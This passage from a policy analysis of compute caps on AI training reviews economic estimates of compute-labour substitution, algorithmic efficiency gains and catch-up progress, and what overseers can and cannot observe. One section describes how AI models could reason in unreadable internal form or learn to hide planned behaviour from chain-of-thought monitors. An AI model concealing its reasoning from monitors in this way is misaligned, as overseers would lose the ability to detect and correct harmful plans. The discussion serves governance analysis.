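| 2 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 3.35 | 2.25 times |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.58 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.49 | no number is enough |

The three cases look fairly similar with the same staff, but the differences become large when the developer hires. At σ = 0.5, research effort cannot exceed 0.5 no matter how many people it hires.

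Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from 2014 to 2024. A company that minimises its research costs will satisfy

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage of a researcher and r is the price of compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the company uses about σ% more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

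This version treats a FLOP of experiment compute as equally useful whatever size of model the company is building. If researchers have to test ideas near full scale, larger models make each useful experiment more expensive. Whitfill and Wu therefore also tried a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments:

E = x × K/T

T is the compute that goes into frontier training, and x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is informative enough, x is 1,000. The estimate of σ is −0.10 when E replaces K. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, developers need experiments and researchers in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of the other.

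Both results come from the same spending pattern. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and its share of research spending rose. When an input gets cheaper and its share of spending rises, buyers are substituting it for other inputs. But frontier training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. If the input is counted in frontier-sized experiments, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't replace it with more researchers.

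Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. They have better data for the version that uses raw compute, but adding training compute to the regression completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if that version were correct. The substitutes estimate is also fragile. It drops to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onward and to 0.89, slightly on the complements side, when they calculate compute prices differently. The experiment-based estimate stays below zero in the same checks.

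The experiment-based estimate has a more basic problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The report is probably the one Epoch AI describes, which listed $3 billion of "compute to train models" and $1 billion for research. If final runs cost only about $500 million, most of the $3 billion must have gone to something else, and the ratio of experiments to final runs was far higher than one to three. This error would affect σ only if the true ratio changed over time, and Whitfill and Wu warn that such a change could make the experiment-based estimate badly wrong.

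### What the two estimates imply under a cap

The developer in the earlier example has 10^26 FLOP a year, split 60:40 between the final run and experiments. A total cap of 10^25 cuts both by a factor of ten. If raw compute is what matters, with σ at 2.58 and γ at 0.5, research effort falls to 46% of its previous level. The developer can restore it by employing 2.5 times as many researchers.

If the number of near-frontier experiments is what matters, the total cap makes no difference. The developer has enough compute for two thirds of a frontier-sized experiment both before the cap (4 × 10^25 divided by 6 × 10^25) and after it, when a frontier-sized experiment is smaller. A single-run cap of 10^25 would raise the number to nine, and researchers would become the scarce input.

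People usually cite the experiment-based estimate as evidence that compute limits research. Compute does limit research when developers keep building larger models, because each new generation needs larger experiments, but a static cap stops that growth. Some of the yearly 2.53-fold increase that Barnett measured may have come from researchers testing ideas on ever larger models, and a cap on model training would end that part of the increase. In that case, the cap would hold research back only if it cut experiments by more than it cut the final run.

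That extrapolates beyond the data, since the frontier kept growing throughout the period Whitfill and Wu studied. It also concerns only methods useful at the permitted size. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues suggest that developers may have favoured methods that pay off mainly in large runs because they expected to keep scaling. A long-term limit on compute might lead them to make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of shift directed technical change.

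Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier estimates of σ inconclusive. They propose that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each research team gets, then measure what each team achieves. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### AI systems as research labour

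Hiring 2.5 times as many experienced researchers would be slow and expensive, but AI systems that do research work could expand a developer's labour much further. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas leading companies now employ thousands.

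With labour on that scale, the value of σ matters a great deal. If labour grows a thousandfold in the CES example while experiment compute stays at 1, research effort rises 266-fold when σ is 2 but does not quite double when σ is 0.5. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the frontier, though researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and may get better at it.

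AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. A cap on training compute doesn't count this use, so it wouldn't limit how many of these systems a developer runs. Under a cap on all computation, running them would leave less compute for the experiments they design. This tradeoff may already be noticeable inside companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

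They also ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in training compute or human staff, which is roughly the position of a developer under a static cap. Better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which help find still better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- The return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, since both have roughly tripled each year.
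- The proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmark results.
- The number of index points gained per unit of growth in the logarithm of efficiency, about 6.5.

One more index point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5). For a rough estimate of the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But the gain per point has probably been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

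One experiment suggests that research labour by AI agents can run into diminishing returns. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. Experiments on a model this small are cheap, so the agents seem to have run out of easy ideas rather than compute.

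Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes two kinds of progress that AI research labour depends on. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency is how much research they produce on those tasks per unit of compute. A developer that improves only capability has to spread its fixed stock of chips over more and more tasks, while one that improves only efficiency is still limited by the tasks that need people.

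Progress with fixed compute and staff therefore accelerates only if the returns to research on capability and on efficiency both exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Acceleration becomes self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations. The model includes the compute used to run AI researchers but not the compute used for experiments, so self-sustaining acceleration would be less likely for a developer short of experiment compute. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

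## How fast efficiency gains erode a fixed ceiling

The compute needed to match a given model falls every year, and published estimates of the annual reduction range from about threefold to about sixtyfold. Much of the spread comes from researchers measuring different things, and the highest estimates are a poor guide to how quickly a capped developer could reach new levels of capability.

### Measuring the fall in required compute

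Researchers usually measure efficiency gains by comparing how much computation models from different years need to reach the same performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

The estimated pace of efficiency gains depends heavily on the performance target. Early methods could reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so later progress toward it looks small, but they might have needed enormous amounts of compute to reach a hard one. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that switching from an easy target to a hard one can change the estimated pace by a factor of about ten.

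For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a standard scaling law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can remove. Ho and colleagues then let the effective values of N and D grow exponentially with the calendar year, as if better algorithms made the same model larger and the same text longer. They fit this model to the data to estimate how much smaller N and D could be each year for the same loss. Since training compute is roughly 6ND, the two savings multiply. Required compute halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), or fell almost threefold a year.

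That estimate covers only pretraining and assumes that every developer's algorithms are equally good at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later review of the evidence, Ho concedes that this assumption is clearly false. He also cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

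Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with benchmark scores. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, placed 179 models on it, and related each model's capability to its training compute F:

capability = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because each family shares a training method. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so required compute fell each year by a factor of

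e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The main weakness is the estimate of k, which is based on only 12 models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a fourfold yearly fall, while using only Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold fall. The full range is 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress.

### Catching up with an existing model

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method on models released from 2023 to 2025. The capability scores came from an index of ten benchmarks maintained by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each of several score levels, Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold in an average that gives more weight to the levels Scher trusted most.

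Estimates for individual capability levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest trend line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a very large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, a difference that a week of algorithmic progress is unlikely to explain. Outliers account for only part of the result, though. When Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the average fell to 44-fold a year, but the median stayed at 16-fold. A direct comparison of two models from Alibaba's Qwen family also fits a fast rate. The newer model outperformed one released seven and a half months earlier while using about a tenth of its training compute.

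The figures may also be too high for other reasons. Newer models may do well partly because their developers trained them with these benchmarks in mind. Many also reason at length before answering, which uses run-time compute that Scher's method doesn't count. Scher's overall estimate is a 20-fold yearly fall, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. One commenter called the method unreliable but forecast a fall of about 13-fold for the year to September 2026, fairly close to Scher's estimate.

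This catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat what some model can already do. Scher distinguishes it from frontier progress, which is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the best models for a given amount of compute.

Catching up to an existing model can be faster because developers know that the goal is achievable, may hear how someone else reached it, and can use distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on.

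### How long a cap would hold

If required compute falls by a constant factor g each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

t = ln 10 / ln g

A thousandfold fall takes three times as long.

| Estimate | Yearly fall, g | Years to fall tenfold | Years to fall a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Scher, median | 16 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
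| Scher, weighted average | 60 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

Suppose the best model at the time of a cap took 10^27 FLOP to train. The last column shows how long a developer would have to wait to legally train its equal under a 10^24 FLOP cap, and the third column shows the wait under a 10^26 FLOP cap.

The uncertainty is wider than the table suggests. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review is a tenfold yearly fall once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Across that interval, a tenfold fall could plausibly take anywhere from seven months to more than three years.

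In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) quotes a range of 3 to 60 and concludes that governments would have to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improved. Barnett adds that restraining AI progress for more than a few months would probably also require some restrictions on research.

But the table mostly describes how soon developers could rebuild existing models with less compute, not how soon they could build better ones. Under the 10^24 cap, developers would begin with a thousandfold gap and plenty of models above the cap to learn from. Once they had matched the best of those, they would have to make new advances themselves, because distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce a capability but copying alone wouldn't take them beyond the best model they learned from. If only one country imposed the cap, foreign developers would keep producing better models to learn from, and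 developers under the cap could keep catching up for much longer.

For progress beyond existing models, the most useful estimate in the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues is that capability rises by about 0.3 points a year on their scale when training compute is held constant. The best models in practice gained 0.55 points a year, but they also benefited from growing compute. The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was 0.56 points, which takes about a year at the historical rate and would take almost two at fixed compute. Using the study's range of 0.1 to 0.5 points a year at fixed compute, it could take from just over one year to more than five.

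This calculation assumes that better algorithms cut required compute by the same factor in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test that assumption. If some methods become more valuable as runs get larger, part of the 0.3 points came from the growth in compute and would disappear under a cap.

### When the gain depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models themselves in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablation experiments, in which a researcher swaps out one component of a model and measures the effect. They compared newer components with older ones in a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters and calculated how much compute each newer one saved at the same loss.

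Most of the savings were small. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.87. A better optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, improved it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of representing word order by 1.44. Different schedules for changing the learning rate made less than a 5% difference.

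They also compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network it replaced in language modelling. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, but multiplying the separately measured gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so combining individual gains this way can exaggerate their joint effect. Even with other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up text and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network at a time, the total gain was about 76-fold. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, almost 300 times as much.

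To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. They subtracted 1.9 from each model's loss, which they treated as the part no model can remove. To reach a remaining loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 2.5, it needed 29 times as much.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew because its loss fell faster as compute rose. The remaining loss was proportional to C^(−0.093) for transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs. To match a transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needed compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage was therefore proportional to about C^0.39, growing about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

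Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they use as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues arrive at a total gain of 3,360:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
| Better split of compute between model size and training text | 3.7 |
| Innovations with a similar effect at every scale | 2.6 |

The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms so that multiplied gains can be added. If this is right, much of the measured progress came from running a few older ideas with more compute, and relatively little came from a steady supply of new ones.

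However, the calculation extrapolates by several orders of magnitude in compute from test models with fewer than 30 million parameters. If the curves are fixed to match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range. The study also stops at 2023, does not test better training data experimentally, and leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers have used heavily since then.

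### Freezing the scale

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain over the same period was perhaps 20-fold at a constant 10^16 FLOP. This is about 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold for developers whose compute was growing. A cap at today's scale would not necessarily slow progress to 1.3-fold a year, because 10^16 FLOP is a tiny training run. A developer held at 10^25 FLOP would keep the full benefit that transformers give at that scale, and would also get the full benefit at that scale of any new architecture its researchers found.

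A developer whose compute is frozen would lose the efficiency growth that comes automatically with scale. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Because the design never changes, the 63% would fall to zero if compute were frozen.

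A lower cap would also reduce the benefit of some new inventions. Suppose researchers discovered an architecture whose advantage over the transformer grew with scale as quickly as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Its advantage would be about 15 times smaller at 10^24 FLOP than at 10^27. Researchers might also overlook it, because such methods can show little benefit, or even hurt performance, in small experiments.

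Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Their results support this for pretraining architectures, if future breakthroughs resemble the transformer.

### Innovations that work in small models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked whether progress could continue if compute were frozen. They sorted innovations into compute-dependent ones, whose main benefits appear at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. From published results, they estimated that the transformer, which they call compute-dependent, cut the training compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50. Rotary embeddings, a way of representing word order, and layer normalisation, both compute-independent, each cut it by a factor of about 1.7.

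They then trained versions of nanoGPT with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They scored each innovation by dividing the number of steps the basic model needed to reach a given loss by the number the modified model needed. A score above 1 means the innovation saves compute.

| Innovation | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
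| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Some methods, such as FlashAttention, save time without changing the mathematics. FlashAttention shortened training on the larger model from 484 minutes to 320 but hardly changed the number of steps.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that the results support their two categories, and that even strict hardware controls could not stop language models from improving. The experiments show useful gains at small scale, but the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If it kept falling, little of it would remain in a model large enough to approach a cap. The compute-dependent methods became less harmful in the larger model, but neither reached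 a gain of 1, so the experiments don't show that they save training compute at any size.

Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and 50,000 steps is about a twelfth of a full nanoGPT training run. The basic model also lacked improvements that developers already use widely, such as layer normalisation. Developers can't gain from adopting these a second time, so the figures don't indicate how many similar improvements remain to be found.

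The two studies also disagree about how much mixture-of-experts designs improve efficiency. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 7- to 11-fold gain that depends on the scale of compute, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate at most a 2-fold gain and treat it as the same at every scale. The 11-fold figure comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differ in many ways besides mixture-of-experts, so the lower estimate seems safer.

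### The part of measured progress that would survive

Catch-up progress would continue under a cap set below the existing frontier, at least until developers had matched the best pre-cap models. This is the fastest kind of progress in the estimates, so a low cap could lose much of its effect within a few years even if algorithms never produced a model better than today's.

Beyond that point, progress would depend on methods that work at the permitted size. In pretraining, the component changes that Gundlach and colleagues measured would add fairly little, and new architectures might add a great deal but are rare. Better training data could matter more. Ho argues in the Epoch AI review that it probably accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. He notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale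 alone. Developers could keep filtering and writing better data under a cap, although a rule like the EU's, which counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, would limit how much of it they could generate.

Improvements after pretraining would probably also continue. The review cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. Part of that gain comes from using more compute when the model answers, which a cap on training would not limit. There is too little public data to estimate a reliable yearly rate for post-training progress, so it could be the largest source of error in any forecast of how long a cap would last.

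A capped frontier would therefore probably keep advancing, but more slowly than it has while compute was growing. The best available starting point is 0.3 points a year, a little over half the historical pace. Scale dependence is a reason to lower that estimate, and faster progress in data and post-training is a reason to raise it.

None of these studies isolates the efficiency gains induced by a cap, because none could compare research under a cap with research without one. Some of the efficient models in Scher's data came from Chinese developers with limited access to chips, but Scher did not compare their rate of progress with that of developers who had plenty. Even as estimates of background gains, the published rates come from a period when training compute was growing. A cap would both stop that growth and change the incentive to do efficiency research, so forecasters could not attribute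 a later change in the rate of progress entirely to the incentive.

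## What overseers cannot see, and the risks that follow

Overseers would have to notice efficiency gains before they could ask whether a cap had sped them up. Suppose a developer trains two successive models at a cap of 10^25 FLOP, using a method three times as efficient for the second. Both runs occupy the same chips for the same number of weeks, use the same amount of electricity and total 10^25 FLOP. The second model is more capable, but the compute records for the two runs look the same.

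### What computation and algorithms leave in view

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare computation with the other ingredients of AI and find it the easiest to govern. They rate each one on how easily outsiders can detect it, how easily someone can keep others from using it, how easily anyone can measure it, and how few companies supply it. The ratings are judgements:

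| | Computation | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Easy to withhold | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Easy to measure | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Medium | Medium | High |

Large clusters are hard to hide. A system of 20,000 H100 chips that Amazon's cloud division announced in 2023 would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking. The biggest data centres cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and a power supply, so an overseer can often learn about one long before any training starts there. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a few cloud companies control most of the data centres outside China that can train large models. The cloud companies know how many chips each customer rents and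 for how long.

Overseers who find a data centre still don't know what its chips are computing. Most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware. In those that hold AI chips, a satellite image can't show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. To learn that, overseers need the owner's records, which may contain customers' private information.

An algorithmic gain may exist only in code, unpublished results or the knowledge of a few researchers. Unlike a chip, a training method can be used by any number of companies at once, and copying it costs almost nothing. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

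A cap would also make compute data less informative. Outsiders can now use the size of a developer's clusters to guess how capable its next models will be. If every leading developer trains right at the cap, an overseer who knows every developer's FLOP count still can't tell who is ahead. This would be true even if the cap led to no additional efficiency research.

### Estimating efficiency from results

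Anyone who knows a model's training compute and performance can estimate how efficiently its developer trained it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) applies this idea to many developers and separates the effects of scale, advances shared across the field, and each developer's private techniques. It measures performance on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The compute needed to reach a fairly low score fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when smaller developers were included. Private techniques and shared advances contributed about equally to these reductions.

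Private techniques mattered less in frontier models than in smaller, more efficient ones. Under a binding cap, leading developers would have to build the best model they can at a fixed size, so their private techniques would probably matter more than they do now.

A secret efficiency gain can show up as a higher test score than a model's compute would predict. Mandatory FLOP reports would help, because outside researchers often have to guess how much compute a model took. Ho and colleagues find that their capability scale can detect rapid accelerations in AI progress. But test scores alone can't establish why a model beat the prediction. It may have a better architecture or better data, or its developer may have trained it with the test in mind.

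These estimates also come late, because no one can evaluate a model until its developer has finished training it, and its price appears later still. A falling price for a given capability may reflect more efficient training, but it may also reflect cheaper chips or a company willing to lose money. If a developer uses a model only internally, outsiders have no score or price on which to base an estimate.

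Publications used to fill part of this gap. In 2020 OpenAI described the architecture, training and data of GPT-3 in detail, and in 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that companies now disclose very little, and that people outside the leading companies poorly understand what is driving progress. They suspect that the leading American and Chinese developers already know most of the general technical facts. If so, the secrecy withholds more from governments and the public than from competitors.

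Auditors working inside a company could learn about a new method before the final run. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, relies heavily on such auditors and notes that METR has had similar access at Anthropic. But it also says regulators will probably have great difficulty telling safety research from research that makes models more capable, because companies know more than regulators do and many projects are both.

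An auditor could also read the code for an important innovation without recognising it. Even its inventors might not recognise its importance if its benefits appeared only in large runs. Algorithmic gains are harder to see than computation, but overseers would eventually detect many of them. The delay before detection might be the length of a training run plus a few weeks of testing if the model were released, but a developer could prolong it for as long as it wanted by keeping the model internal.

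### Whether a cap encourages secrecy

Developers already have commercial reasons to hide their methods. A cap can strengthen those reasons by taking away a leading developer's advantage in compute, which makes secret methods more valuable.

In the earlier example, two developers divide a fixed amount of revenue in proportion to their effective compute. If one has four times as much compute as the other, it receives 80% of the revenue. If it then doubles its efficiency and keeps the method secret, its share rises to 89%. If it instead publishes the method and its rival adopts it, its share returns to 80%, so secrecy is worth 9 percentage points of the revenue.

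If a cap gives both developers the same compute, each starts with a 50% share. Secretly doubling efficiency raises the inventor's share to 67%, so secrecy is worth 17 percentage points. Secrecy also becomes more valuable to the developer that used to have less compute, which would have gained only 13 points from the same secret before the cap. If the two had equal compute before the cap, the value of secrecy doesn't change.

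In practice, a cap may reduce openness only slightly, because leading developers already publish so little. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues observed that companies were increasingly withholding even the amount of compute used for their main models.

### Reasoning that people cannot read

People also call AI systems opaque when nobody can follow how they reach an answer. Many current models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before answering. A person or another AI system can read these steps for signs that the model is planning something harmful. A model could instead do long stretches of its reasoning in internal numbers that people can't interpret. Developers can also make the written steps less trustworthy by training the model to avoid certain statements in them, because the model may learn to omit those statements while continuing the behaviour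 they described.

Whether a model's reasoning is readable is a separate matter from whether the method behind it is secret. A company could publish every detail of a method that produces unreadable reasoning.

Keeping a model's reasoning readable may reduce its efficiency. The AI Futures Project argues that a limit on the risk each company may create would reward safer but more expensive designs, such as models that avoid long stretches of reasoning people can't interpret. Under such a rule, companies might even coordinate to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient, because assessors would then assign each company a lower risk.

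A compute cap offers no such reward. If a developer limited to 10^25 FLOP chose the less efficient algorithm, its effective compute would fall to 10^24 FLOP. Without a cap, it could make up the loss by paying for ten times as much compute. Under the cap, it would have to accept a weaker model, which makes the safer method harder to justify. This is an inference from the AI Futures Project's argument, which concerns risk limits, not compute caps.

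Some safety measures would avoid this problem. Using one AI system to monitor another takes computation at run time, which a training cap doesn't restrict, and a cap on individual training runs may leave a developer with spare chips for it. A capped developer also has an incentive to let its models reason for longer before answering, which gives overseers more to read as long as the reasoning is in ordinary language.

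The evidence for a general link between efficiency and unreadable reasoning is weak. The AI Futures Project's tenfold figure is an example, not a measurement. The innovations covered in earlier studies, such as FlashAttention, better optimisers and normalisation layers, have no obvious effect on whether a model reasons in words. A future method could well be both efficient and unreadable, and a developer under a compute cap would then be more tempted to use it. Researchers would have to compare models trained by more and less efficient methods to show that efficiency tends to make reasoning less readable.

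### The access and performance effects

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard dataset cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a developer that spends the same amount as before gets a better model.

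The extended version, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), expresses this as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer invests, f_h converts money into FLOP, and f_a converts FLOP into performance p. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. A cap adds a limit in the middle:

p = f_a(min(f_h(i), cap))

Cheaper chips then help poorer developers reach the cap but can't take anyone past it, while better algorithms still improve everyone's models.

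In the model without a cap, large investors discover each new capability first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually by individuals and academic researchers. The large investors stay ahead because the same efficiency gains that help others catch up also improve their own models. Pilz and colleagues argue that if dangerous capabilities first appear at a few well-known companies, governments can supervise those companies closely and prepare before the capabilities spread.

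A cap weakens that pattern because it stops the leaders from adding compute while smaller developers can keep adding it up to the same limit. felipecalerof similarly argues that capping each company's research compute would restrict only the leaders and let more followers catch up with them. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, where a run costs roughly $7 million, there could be a great many followers. The leaders' remaining advantage would come from private techniques, better data and skilled staff.

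Sastry and colleagues are optimistic for a related reason. They accept that reaching any given capability takes less compute each year, but they expect the most capable models to keep coming from a few developers with very large clusters, whom governments can regulate. That assumes leading developers keep using more compute, which a binding cap prevents.

A smaller lead would also make some defences harder. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their stronger models to find security flaws before people with weaker models exploit them. A cap would reduce this advantage in quality, though leading developers could still run many more copies. In some fields, a lead may not help much. For example, even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker one.

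### A scenario with and without a cap

The effect on risk depends on how quickly different developers would have reached a dangerous capability without the cap. Suppose training a model with this capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and leading developers use 10^25 FLOP, which is also the cap. Suppose too that governments monitor every cluster that can handle a run of that size, and that unmonitored groups can use at most 10^24 FLOP, a limit that stays fixed.

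Without a cap, leading developers' training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, which is at the low end of the published estimates. To begin with, assume that everyone benefits from efficiency gains immediately and equally. The scenario gives these times:

| Case | Yearly growth in efficiency | Leading developers reach the capability | Unmonitored groups reach it | Time between |
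|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 3-fold | 0.9 years | 4.2 years | 3.3 years |
| Cap, efficiency growth unchanged | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Cap with induced gains | 4-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| Cap that slows research | 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |

With induced efficiency gains, a leading developer can legally train the dangerous model below the cap after 1.7 years. It can do this while using chips that the government monitors and while reporting its compute accurately. If the cap is the only rule, nobody has to test the model, and officials may assume it is safe because it is below the cap. The developer may not recognise the danger either, since some capabilities are discovered only after many people have used a model.

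Without the cap, however, the same developer would have had this model after 11 months, so the cap has delayed it by about nine months despite the efficiency gains it induced. For the model to arrive sooner with the cap than without it, the cap would have to raise efficiency growth from threefold to more than twelvefold a year, enough to replace all the growth in compute that it prevented. The evidence on research costs does not suggest an effect that large.

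Some dangerous models might be below the limit from the start. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP to train. Because of this problem, President Biden's revoked executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A general cap of 10^25 would not restrict such models, however slowly algorithms improved.

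The efficiency gains a cap induces can make the risk from unmonitored groups greater than it would be without a cap. These groups reach the capability after 3.3 years instead of 4.2. The period between the capability's first appearance and its spread shrinks from 3.3 years to 1.7, so governments have about half as long to study the danger and prepare. Part of that reduction occurs because the leaders reach the capability later. If the cap leaves efficiency growth unchanged, the period still shortens, but unmonitored groups don't reach the capability any sooner.

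The cap could slow research by leaving too little compute for experiments or by ruling out gains that appear only at scale. Both dates would then be later.

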